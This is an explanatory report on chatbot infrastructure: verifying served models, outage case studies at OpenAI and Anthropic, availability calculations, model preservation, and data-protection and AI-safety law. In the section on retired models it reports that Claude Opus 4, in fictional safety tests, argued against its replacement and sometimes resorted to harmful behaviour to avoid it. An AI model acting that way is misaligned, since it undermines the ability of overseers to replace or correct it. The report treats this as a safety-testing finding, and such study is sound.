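The few measurements suggest the problem is real. In mid-2024 Gao and colleagues tested nine companies that rented out access to four of Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 access points, the replies differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. The result doesn't show why, but a company may have compressed the model to save money or made a mistake in its settings.

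In September 2025 Anthropic explained that three separate faults had made Claude's replies worse in August and early September. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 16% of them in the worst hour, to servers set up for much longer prompts. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third, in the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips, could drop the most probable token from the candidates for the next token.

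None of these faults altered the weights file, so a hash check would have passed. They were also hard to detect from inside the company. Anthropic's usual tests didn't clearly show the decline users reported, and misdirected requests tended to keep going to the same servers, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

A provider can also substitute a model that may be better than the one it promised. According to Anthropic, for example, Moonshot gave some Kimi users replies from Claude.

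### How outsiders test a model

One reply can't show which model wrote it. Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to a certain question 70% of the time and a substitute does so 60% of the time. Comparing the two on that question alone takes about 350 replies from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Gao and colleagues get more out of each reply by comparing whole texts over many prompts. They collect replies from the service and from a reference copy of the weights, and score how similar each pair of replies is. Writing k for that score, the test calculates:

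MMD² = average k(service, service) + average k(reference, reference) − 2 × average k(service, reference)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a set of replies from the service with a set of reference replies. If both sets come from the same model, replies from the service resemble the reference replies as much as they resemble each other, and the MMD is close to zero. A larger value suggests that the models differ. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration. Two independent tests would raise a 77.4% chance of detection to about 95%, but would also roughly double the chance of a false alarm.

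The tester needs the reference weights, which rules out Claude, Gemini and most of OpenAI's models. For a closed model, a customer can only save replies and compare them with later ones. The comparison can reveal a change, but not which version the provider promised. The change may also be an update the provider announced.

Another method, used by a tool called LLMmap, identifies a model by sending it carefully chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. LLMmap told 42 versions apart with more than 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, even when the application added its own hidden instructions. This could expose a reseller that sells one well-known model under the name of another. It is less suited to detecting a lightly compressed copy of the right model.

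Neither method can check whether the customer was billed for the right number of tokens. Reasoning models often produce more than ten times as many hidden tokens as visible ones, and the customer pays for both. Some researchers have designed proofs that a provider could send with each reply. One of these, zkLLM, can prove mathematically that a particular model of up to 13 billion weights produced the result, but each proof takes up to 15 minutes. Other designs check fingerprints of the model's internal calculations or of the tokens it used, which takes much less computation but gives weaker guarantees. All of these need the provider's cooperation, as does attestation, in which the hardware signs a record of what it has loaded.

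A dishonest provider could also try to recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Customers can make this harder by testing with prompts that look like their ordinary ones, at irregular times and from more than one account.

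## Which of the three must be available for a chatbot to keep answering?

To write a reply, a chatbot needs its model weights and the text of the current conversation. It doesn't use its training data, and it needs the conversation log only for some jobs, such as reopening an old chat. Several of the worst outages began in the login systems, caches and management software around these three stores.

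### The path of one message

Suppose a woman asked a health chatbot about a sore throat yesterday. Today she reopens that chat and asks whether she can take amoxicillin, which is a kind of penicillin. Providers differ in the details, but her message goes through roughly six steps:

1. At login, the program checks her password, or a pass that her phone saved earlier, against her account record. It reads none of the three stores.
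2. It fetches the earlier turns of the chat from the conversation log.
3. It builds the context from the provider's standing instructions, those earlier turns, her new question and her saved memories, which include a note that she is allergic to penicillin. It may also search a database of documents, such as a list of medicines.
4. During inference, the machines apply the weights to the context and produce the reply one token at a time. They read the weights but never write to them.
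5. Safety classifiers, which look for dangerous content, check the question, the reply or both. If they flag something, the program may write a copy to the safety records.
6. The program saves the question and the reply to the log, along with telemetry such as the time and the number of tokens.

Training data plays no part in any of these steps, because whatever the model retained from it is already in the weights.

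The classifiers are usually models too, so their own weights must also be in memory. If the classifiers fail, the provider can either send replies unchecked or hold them back. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company applies its real-time classifiers to all traffic, even from customers whose chats it doesn't store. A provider that keeps strictly to such a rule must stop answering when its classifiers fail, so it needs them as much as the main model.

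### What inference needs

Inference depends little on stored conversations. *Using the Messages API*, from Anthropic, describes a stateless interface, which carries nothing over from one request to the next, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation every time. The developer can even write Claude's earlier replies by hand, and the model continues from them as it would from real ones.

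OpenAI also treats each request for text as independent. Developers can have its interface store conversations or switch the storage off. In one mode, if OpenAI's server can't find an earlier response that a request refers to, the developer's program has to send the full context again, so the conversation can continue only if the developer kept a copy of that context.

Sending everything each time sounds wasteful. If every turn adds t tokens, a conversation of n turns sends this many in total:

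tokens sent = t × n × (n + 1) / 2

Twenty turns of 500 tokens make a conversation of 10,000 tokens, but the program sends 105,000 in total because it resends the earlier turns with each request. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that OpenAI's programming tool Codex works this way because stateless requests are simpler for the provider and suit customers who don't allow OpenAI to store their data. Most of the cost is in running the model, and the prompt cache reduces that cost. If the cache is empty, the reply takes longer and costs more, but the model can still write it.

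Codex also has to handle the model's hidden reasoning from earlier turns. Bolin says that the customer's computer stores this text in encrypted form and sends it back with each request. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI stores the decryption key but not the text. OpenAI therefore can't restore the text if the customer loses it, and the customer's copy can't be decrypted if OpenAI loses the key.

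An open-weight model can keep answering on an offline laptop, without access to its developer's training data or anyone's chat history. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) presents two open-weight models, one with 21 billion weights that needs 16 gigabytes of memory and one with 117 billion that runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

A chatbot needs all of its weights to keep answering. The larger model uses only 5.1 billion of its weights for each token, but a router chooses a different set each time, so the machine has to keep all of them ready.

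A machine that has loaded the weights into memory can keep answering even if the weights file on disk disappears. The provider needs the file again when a machine restarts or when demand requires more machines. Reading a terabyte of weights at 2 gigabytes per second takes more than eight minutes, and longer if thousands of machines restart together and read from the same storage.

### When the log, memories or documents matter

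A chatbot can answer a new question without any stored conversation, but the woman with the sore throat asked one that depends on yesterday's conversation. If the program can't fetch it, it can show her an error message or start a fresh chat. Either is annoying, but she can see that something is missing.

Missing memories are more dangerous. Without the note about a user's penicillin allergy, the chatbot may tell her that she can take amoxicillin, and nothing on her screen will show that the note is missing.

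In November 2025 some users lost their ChatGPT memories. OpenAI restored them in stages and warned that people who had created new memories during the incident might still see gaps. It later reported that all affected services had recovered. OpenAI didn't say in its notices whether ChatGPT alerted users that it was answering without their memories.

Document stores can fail independently of the chatbot that searches them, especially if another company runs them. Claude and ChatGPT can both connect to Microsoft 365, which holds many companies' email, files and calendars. Mint's *Anthropic Claude AI down, Status update* reported that trouble at Microsoft made those connections slow or unreliable for both chatbots on 12 November 2026. All Anthropic could do was work with Microsoft while Microsoft restarted its servers. An employee could presumably still ask Claude to explain a legal term, but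 perhaps not to find a contract stored there.

The next morning many people couldn't use Claude because of an unrelated fault, which Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, and platform.claude.com* (2026) reported as a problem with logging in. Mint treats the two faults as separate, and they occurred at different steps of the path.

### Outages that spared the model

On 11 March 2026, after routine maintenance at Anthropic, the main database behind the Claude app became so slow that requests stalled or failed. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026) gives the times of the outage as 14:17 to 17:11 UTC. New logins to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also failed, but the developer interface worked normally throughout. Programs that sent their own conversation history could still get replies, so the weights and the machines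 running them must have been working.

The March 2023 leak at OpenAI is a second test, because OpenAI restored ChatGPT before it restored the chat history. The leak started in a cache, where OpenAI kept copies of user information to avoid querying its main database for every request. The cache ran on Redis, a program for fast temporary storage. OpenAI's servers shared a pool of connections to Redis, and each connection worked like two queues, one for requests and one for answers.

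OpenAI explained that the fault occurred when a server cancelled a request after sending it but before receiving the answer. The answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection received it, even if that request came from a different user. Usually the leftover data was of the wrong type and the user got an error. Sometimes the type matched, and the program accepted another user's data as the right answer.

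At 1 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its server software that caused many more cancelled requests. Some users then saw titles from other people's chat history, and possibly the first message of someone else's new chat. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period, including names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes that very few people's details reached someone else, because the other person would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page during those hours.

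After OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, it restored the service before the conversation history. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023) includes a notice from 21:14 UTC on 20 March that reads, "Service is restored, but conversation history is still not available." At 02:54 UTC the next morning, the company had restored service to all users and was still working on the history. Digital Trends (2023) quoted the later notice and gave the same time for the full return of the service, 7:54 p.m. Pacific time on 20 March.

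People used ChatGPT without their old chats for more than five hours. Most of the history returned later, but OpenAI told users that they wouldn't be able to retrieve chats from the morning of 20 March, according to TechRadar's *It wasn't just you, ChatGPT just fixed a 'significant' bug* (2023). OpenAI said this was to make sure the problem didn't happen again. The outage inconvenienced far more people than the missing chats did, but it ended the same day, while anyone who had drafted something useful that morning had lost it.

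### Outages that cut users off from it

Claude began returning errors at 14:00 UTC on 29 September 2026, and by 14:36 existing chats were mostly working again. A second fault still stopped many people from logging in, starting new chats or uploading files until 14:59. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) includes advice to people already logged in not to log out, since a login saved on a phone could still work when a correct password did not.

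A week earlier, errors had affected several Claude models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, for 80 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) doesn't give the cause. The errors depended on which model was used and affected both the app and the developer interface, so the fault was probably in inference. Users could try switching to a different model, which wouldn't help with a login failure.

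ChatGPT's outage of 19 July 2026 also began with login. According to OpenAI (2026), maintenance at its cloud supplier disabled one copy of a database behind its identity service, which establishes who each user is. The other copies in that region couldn't handle the full load. Requests slowed and failed, which made the caches less useful and sent more work to the database. The system should have moved users to other regions automatically but didn't move enough, and protective software began rejecting requests to prevent a worse overload. For about an hour, some people couldn't load or continue their chats, and some requests to Codex failed.

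International Business Times Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?* reported more trouble on 30 November, when many ChatGPT users saw the message "Unable to load conversation", and on 1 December, when some couldn't open older chats. OpenAI had not explained either failure at that point.

News reports of outages often rely on Downdetector, a site that counts public complaints. TechRadar's *Is Claude down?* (2026) cites more than 11,800 reports at one point during the September login failure. Such counts are useful for detecting a problem but are a poor guide to what has failed. Early on 1 December, a fault at OpenAI affected only the pages where customers check their usage, yet users blamed ChatGPT in more than 80% of the complaints at the time.

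### How telemetry took down every OpenAI service

On 11 December 2024, a new program that collected telemetry about OpenAI's own machines caused ChatGPT, the developer interface and the video generator Sora to fail together (OpenAI, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, 2024).

OpenAI organises its machines into hundreds of clusters with Kubernetes, a program for managing large numbers of computers. Each cluster has a control plane, which does the administration, and a data plane, which does the work, including inference. In principle the data plane can run without the control plane for a while. But its services find each other through DNS, a directory that depended on the control plane.

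The new program made every machine in a cluster send demanding requests to the control plane. Each request took more work in a larger cluster, so the load rose steeply with cluster size. OpenAI had seen no problem when it tried the program on a smaller test cluster, but on the large clusters it overwhelmed the control plane. Services kept working at first because they had saved copies of the directory, but these expired over the next 20 minutes. By then OpenAI had installed the program almost everywhere.

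Engineers found the cause at 3:16 p.m. Pacific time, the same minute that customers began to notice. But they needed more than an hour to bring back the first cluster, because removing the program required the control plane that the program had disabled. They reduced the size of the clusters, blocked some requests and added capacity until they could reach the control plane. Even then, some clusters stayed slow because many services were trying to download what they needed at the same time. Everything was working again at 7:38 p.m., more than four hours after the trouble began.

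OpenAI didn't report any damage to weights, logs or training data. Inference failed because the services around the model couldn't find one another. Telemetry deserves its low FIPS 199 availability rating, because a chatbot could do without it for a week. But the program that collects it may still be able to stop the whole service, so the provider has to test that program as carefully as the ones that answer users.

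### How caches and spare copies can spread a fault

In *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users*, OpenAI engineer Bohan Zhang (2026) describes how the company tries to prevent this kind of spread. He writes about a PostgreSQL database with one primary copy, which handles every change, and nearly 50 read-only replicas in several regions. If the primary fails, nobody can save anything new, but the most important requests only read data, so the replicas can still answer them. A standby copy can then take over as the primary.

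A cache in front of the database answers most queries. When the cache fails, all those queries reach the database at once, slow down, time out and get retried. If every failed request is retried up to three times, the load on the database can reach four times its normal level when it is least able to handle it. Zhang says several serious incidents followed this pattern. OpenAI now lets only one request at a time fetch a missing item, while others for the same item wait for the result. It also limits the number of requests and spaces out the retries.

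OpenAI also sends low-priority queries to different machines from high-priority ones, so a badly written new feature is less likely to slow down everything else. Zhang reports only one incident of the highest severity in this database over the previous 12 months. It happened when a new image generator attracted more than 100 million sign-ups in a week and writes rose more than tenfold.

### Calculating uptime

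Engineers express availability as the share of time that a service works. If a reply requires three services and they fail independently of each other, the overall share is the product of the three:

overall availability = a₁ × a₂ × a₃

Suppose the services are login, inference and saving to the log, and each works 99.9% of the time:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

In a 720-hour month, each service is down for about 43 minutes, but the chatbot is down for about 2.2 hours. The March 2026 database failure lasted 2.9 hours, which is more than the downtime allowed in a month at 99.7% availability.

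The provider can cut this by saving logs in the background. The program sends the reply first, puts a copy in a queue and writes it to the log when the log is ready. Saving is then no longer a condition for answering:

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.998

The chatbot is now down for about 1.4 hours a month. Zhang says OpenAI uses "lazy writes" in places to smooth out sudden peaks.

The drawback is that a crash can destroy a queue before the program has saved its contents. The user gets her reply but finds it missing the next day. Anthropic warned after the September outage that some messages sent between 14:00 and 14:59 might not have been saved. OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT* (2026) has a similar warning about voice conversations on 30 November. Neither company attributed this to a queue, though a lost queue would have the same effect. A provider can reduce the risk by storing the queue on two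 machines before it sends the reply, although this makes replies depend slightly on storage again.

Background saving also doesn't help with step two, because continuing an old chat still requires reading the log. If the chat is already open, the user's browser could send back the turns on the screen, as developers' programs do. But then a user, or malicious software on her computer, could alter the chatbot's earlier replies, so the provider would have to check them against the log anyway.

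Spare copies change the arithmetic more than anything else. If either of two copies can do the whole job, the service fails only when both do:

1 − (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.999999

That leaves less than three seconds of downtime a month, but only if each copy can carry the full load alone. If the traffic needs both, losing either one causes an outage, and the availability of the pair falls to 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. The service is then less reliable than it would be on one large machine. OpenAI's identity database was in roughly this position in July 2026, and the company now plans to verify that its services can survive the loss of a copy.

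Both formulas assume that failures are independent, but services that rely on the same network or management software tend to fail together, as OpenAI's did in 2024. Because these outages overlap, the simple product underestimates the availability of a chain of necessary services, while the formula for spare copies greatly overestimates availability.

A provider's published uptime is also an average. OpenAI notes on its status pages that the figures combine all subscription levels, models and types of error, so an individual customer may have higher or lower uptime. Someone who always opens a new chat depends on fewer systems than someone who returns to one long conversation.

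### What the stores are needed for later

A chatbot can answer without its training set and old logs, but its provider still has reason to look after them, because it will need them if something goes wrong with the model.

The provider needs the training data for repairs, because retraining without the poisoned documents may be the only way to remove a backdoor. Records of where each document came from are useful even if the provider never retrains. If a publisher discovers that someone altered its website for a month, the provider can search those records for pages collected from the site during that month and test the model on the subjects they covered. With only the weights, it would have little idea what to test.

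Logs are the main evidence of misuse, and some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. Anthropic gives this as a reason for storing chats with its most capable models for 30 days. A single question about a piece of laboratory equipment is harmless, but it may look suspicious next to 200 related questions from linked accounts. The campaigns to copy Claude through thousands of fake accounts were visible only as patterns across many requests.

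Providers also need logs to find out whom they have harmed. After the March 2023 leak, OpenAI searched its logs to check that messages were available only to the right users. It combined several sources of data to identify and notify the people affected, and improved its logging to confirm that the fault had stopped. Without good logs, OpenAI might have had to notify everyone or guess who was affected.

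An auditor investigating a reply that gave someone dangerous medical advice needs the exact version of the weights that produced it, the full context and the settings in force at the time. The visible chat isn't enough, because the context may have included a saved memory that the user has since edited or a document that has since changed. The auditor may also have to run the same context many times to see how often the advice comes up.

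An auditor can wait a few days for a file, and a training team can wait longer. At an assumed 5 kilobytes of text per page, a corpus of 97 billion pages takes up about 485 terabytes. Restoring it from a backup at 10 gigabits per second would take about four and a half days. That delay would hardly matter for a training run, though it would be a disaster for a login database.

### What can wait and what can't be replaced

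Engineers set two limits for each system. The recovery time objective is the longest outage they will accept. The recovery point objective is the largest amount of recent data they are prepared to lose, measured in time. Login needs a short recovery time. An archive of training data can have a long one, but its recovery point objective should be zero.

The two columns below separate a temporary outage from a permanent loss:

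| What is missing | For one day | For good |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the current model | The chatbot can't answer once its machines restart | The provider has to train again and gets a different model |
| Training data | No effect on replies | Some web pages no longer exist, and the provider has to pay experts to write new examples |
| Visible history | Users can start new chats | Users have only what they copied themselves |
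| Saved memories | Replies may ignore an allergy | Users have to remember what they once told the chatbot |
| Safety records | Investigations pause | Repeat offenders look like new users |

A provider that loses the weights cannot recreate them exactly, even if it still has all the training data. A new training run normally starts from different random numbers, and small differences in data order or machine behaviour change the result further. The new model may score the same on tests and still answer many individual questions differently.

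Replicas don't protect against every permanent loss. Zhang says that OpenAI's replicas lag behind the primary by almost nothing, which is ideal when a machine breaks. But if a faulty program or an intruder deletes a million chats from the primary, the replicas lose them almost at once too. A provider needs separate backups that ordinary software can't alter, including versions from before the damage. It also has to practise restoring them, and to check restored weights and training data against their hashes.

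Backups need to be as confidential as the originals. Log backups must also follow the provider's deletion rules, or restoring one will bring back chats that users deleted.

### Keeping retired models

Providers regularly replace their models, and a chatbot doesn't need a retired model's weights to keep answering. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

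Anthropic gives several reasons. Some users prefer a particular older model, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. In safety tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour when it had no other way to avoid being replaced. Anthropic hopes to reduce that risk by handling retirement in a way models find less concerning. It also considers it possible that models have interests that deserve some weight, though it calls this reason the most speculative.

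Storing a model is far cheaper than offering it to the public. A trillion weights at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive. To answer users, the provider has to hold that terabyte in the memory of at least 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, and reserve them day and night even if few people use the model. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to how many models it serves.

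On 5 January 2026, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the full process under this promise. It still kept Opus 3 available to all paying users of the Claude app, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) explains that Opus 3 was especially popular with users and researchers, and that the company isn't promising to do the same for every model.

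Anthropic's promise covers the weights but not the training data, so the company could run an old model again but might not be able to rebuild or correct it. To run the model, Anthropic also needs the matching list of tokens, the model's architecture and software that works on whatever processors it has by then. The promise doesn't mention these, although a company that intends to bring models back would presumably keep them. The promise also leaves open what would happen to the weights if Anthropic closed or another company bought it.

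## What do laws and standards require?

Anthropic's promise to keep its retired models' weights is voluntary, but the law requires chatbot providers to take other precautions. Which ones apply depends mostly on whether the data is about people and how capable the model is. A provider can ignore a voluntary standard without breaking the law, though a regulator or customer may still use it to judge whether the provider was careful.

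### Personal data in training sets and logs

The strictest general rules are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), published on EUR-Lex. It covers any information about an identifiable person and also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. A phone number in a crawled web page is personal data, and so is most of a conversation log. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

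Article 32 of the GDPR requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk", so chats about suicide need stronger protection than error codes, much as they would under FIPS 199. The article covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as resilience. Suitable measures include encryption, regular security tests and the ability to restore access to data quickly after an incident. The company may take cost and available technology into account.

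Under the GDPR, a "personal data breach" includes accidental loss or alteration of personal data as well as leaks, so the loss of users' ChatGPT memories in November 2025 could qualify even if no outsider read them. The company in charge of the data must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning about a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company normally has to tell them too. If 302.ai was subject to the GDPR and read Cybernews's warning on 11 August, its deadline for telling the regulator was 14 August, more than three weeks before Cybernews saw that the storage was closed.

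The GDPR also covers suppliers such as labelling contractors. A company may use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees of security. The contract must require them to delete or return the personal data when the work ends, and they must report a breach to the company without undue delay.

Article 5 of the GDPR lets a company keep data that identifies people only for as long as its purpose requires. It doesn't set a number of days, so each provider has to choose its own retention periods and be able to justify them.

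Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased. They can use this right when the company no longer needs the data, when they withdraw the consent the company relied on, or when the company processed the data unlawfully. The company normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex. It can refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal claim or a legal obligation, which may include a court order to keep logs.

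Article 11 also limits the right to erasure. If a company can show that it can't tell whose data it holds, the right doesn't apply unless the person provides information that identifies them. For example, if a provider has separated chats from users' accounts, a user might have to supply a distinctive passage so that the provider could find the right chat.

Fines for breaking the security rules in Article 32 of the GDPR go up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are twice as high for violating the regulation's basic principles or people's rights.

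### Do the weights contain personal data?

Someone whose address is in a training set can ask the provider to delete it from the set. It is less clear whether they can also demand its removal from a model that memorized it, because that depends on whether the weights count as personal data.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that an LLM's weights don't contain personal data. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) bases this partly on the way models split text into tokens. A model processes the name "Mia Müller" as fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Its weights make "ller" a likely continuation of "Mü", but also "he", which forms "Mühe", the German word for effort. On this view, the weights contain patterns of language and no facts about Mia Müller. By contrast, IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers point to a particular person,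 which is why EU judges have treated them as personal data.

The commissioner also argued that extracting personal data from a model takes too much effort for the model to count as containing it. Under EU case law, data is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate time or cost. Extraction attacks take expertise, and the commissioner argued that attackers also need the original training data to check what they have found. Getting around a provider's safeguards might also be illegal in Germany. The commissioner therefore accepted erasure requests for a chatbot's input and output but not for the model. The paper also said that a company could lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

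Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, took a different view. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The EDPB considers a model anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in its training data: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that a user could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Both must be judged against all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

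Whether a model counts as anonymous depends on the model and on who can access it. A model that only a hospital's staff can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download. The EDPB also expects a company that adopts another developer's model to check whether the developer trained it lawfully, which is stricter than Hamburg's position. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use.

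Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak. An ordinary text file also stores a name as separate characters, yet it contains the name. What matters is whether the fragments come out together and form a true statement about a real person. The argument about effort is better, but newer evidence has weakened it. In the book experiments, two commercial models reproduced long passages without a jailbreak. An attacker can also check a phone number without the training data, by dialing it. Still, experiments with famous books don't show that a typical person's data is at risk.

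The EDPB's test applies to each person, so a good average result isn't enough if a few people are exposed, as in the audit of medical imaging models. Differential privacy is the most direct way to meet the test. Leautier, an engineer at the French regulator, says it can produce an anonymous model if the developer adds enough noise.

In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused. Two people who attended the hearing told the law professor Pesch that Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, abandoned his earlier view there (*AI hot mess*), but the official minutes record only that he spoke. Fuchs later told Computer Weekly that he still thought Meta should stop and that he expected the EU's Court of Justice to decide the matter eventually (*Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s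 highest court*).

Opinion in Germany was still divided after the EDPB's decision. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, summarise 30 replies to a consultation by Germany's federal regulator, more than half of them from business. One-sixth of respondents said language models are always anonymous, one-sixth said they never are, and the rest wanted a decision based on the risk in each case. On erasure, 76% favoured measures around the model, such as output filters, and only 4% thought unlearning was usable. Bortnikov and Gosten call the filters "Symptombekämpfung" (treating the symptoms) because the data stays in the weights.

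Courts have considered a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the court held that model weights can be a copy of a text, even though the weights store it as probabilities, if simple prompts reproduce it largely intact. The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that the judges inferred memorization from matches too long and complex to be coincidental. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) notes that the Suno judgment isn't final and that the OpenAI case is on appeal.

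An English judge decided the other way in the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes image generators. The judge held that the model's weights had never contained a copy of Getty's pictures. But Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, points out that Getty neither alleged nor proved that the model had memorized any of them, so the English and German rulings conflict less than they seem to.

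None of these judgments applies the GDPR, which protects even a single phone number if it relates to an identifiable person. But the German court's reasoning weakens the argument that storing information as probabilities means the weights don't contain it.

### The EU's rules for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act protects the weights of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whether or not the weights contain personal data. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add others. The provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

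The Act doesn't define "adequate". The safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign still have to obey Article 55 and show in another way that they comply.

Each signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, roughly the attackers at RAND's SL3. The code then lists ways to protect unpublished weights:

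- keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- prevent copying to devices the company doesn't manage, for example with automatic alerts
- encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only in temporary memory
- restrict the software through which staff can reach the weights
- screen employees who might gain access
- have outside experts test the defences

A company can use other measures if they achieve the same goal. The protections end once the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The code also exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of its weights, the signatory sends a first report within five days of learning of the breach.

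Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below SL3 on RAND's scale. The Act doesn't refer to that scale, so it isn't clear that the Commission would consider this level of protection adequate.

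### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by staff or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a company could probably comply by following a modest plan. Companies may leave out details if publishing them would weaken security.

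Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of the weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so if a spy copied a model, the company might have nothing to report under this rule. A company that had signed the EU code would normally have to report the same theft within five days.

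New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the security of their weights, and it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could find that a company isn't following its framework, which outsiders can't easily tell from the published text.

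Fines under the state laws are small for companies of this size. California can impose up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act.

Anthropic keeps its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, covers weight protection and incident response under SB 53 and other laws. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contains what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law.

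### Rules against tampering

Article 15 of the AI Act is the most specific legal rule on data poisoning. It requires "high-risk" systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes and attacks on confidentiality. The article mentions backups as a way to keep a system working after a fault. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk that the system's biased output shapes its later training.

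High-risk systems include some that sort job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. A general chatbot isn't automatically one of them, so Article 15 wouldn't normally apply to the false bank helpline. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in most cases until December 2027 at the latest.

For other chatbots, the main detailed advice on training data is voluntary. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. They recommend buying or collecting data from reliable sources and recording its provenance in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. They also recommend checking data with cryptographic hashes and signing every approved change.

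The agencies advise people who compile datasets of web links to publish a hash for each file. They also recommend filtering the data and checking it for anomalies before training, which could catch pages that were false from the start.

### Adapting NIST's catalogue to AI

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls, counting optional additions. It is mandatory for US federal agencies and voluntary for private companies. Many of its controls apply to a chatbot without much change. "Least privilege", for example, means an engineer who tests replies doesn't also get permission to copy the weights. Other controls require checks for unauthorised changes to files, and backups that the organisation has practised restoring.

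The catalogue is less clear about things that ordinary software doesn't have. For example, a control on information integrity doesn't specify how many clean examples a hospital needs to test a model for a backdoor. In August 2025 NIST proposed five "overlays", which select the relevant controls and explain how to apply them to AI. They cover predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, developers, and people who use generative AI. RAND's SL3 controls are a more specialised adaptation, aimed at preventing weight theft.

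A company can also have its management of AI certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, as Anthropic has. The certificate shows that an auditor has checked how the company organises its work on AI, but it doesn't guarantee that the model weights are secure against theft.

### Which duties apply to which data

The table below shows the main rule for each type of data and each property. Some binding duties are fairly loose. The GDPR requires protection in proportion to the risk, and Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires only an "adequate" level. Contracts can add duties, for example when a publisher licenses its books for training.

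| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data in training sets | Binding duty: GDPR | Binding duty: GDPR | Binding duty: GDPR |
| Other training data | Voluntary standard: *AI Data Security* | Voluntary standard: *AI Data Security*; binding for high-risk systems once Article 15 applies | Voluntary standard: SP 800-53 |
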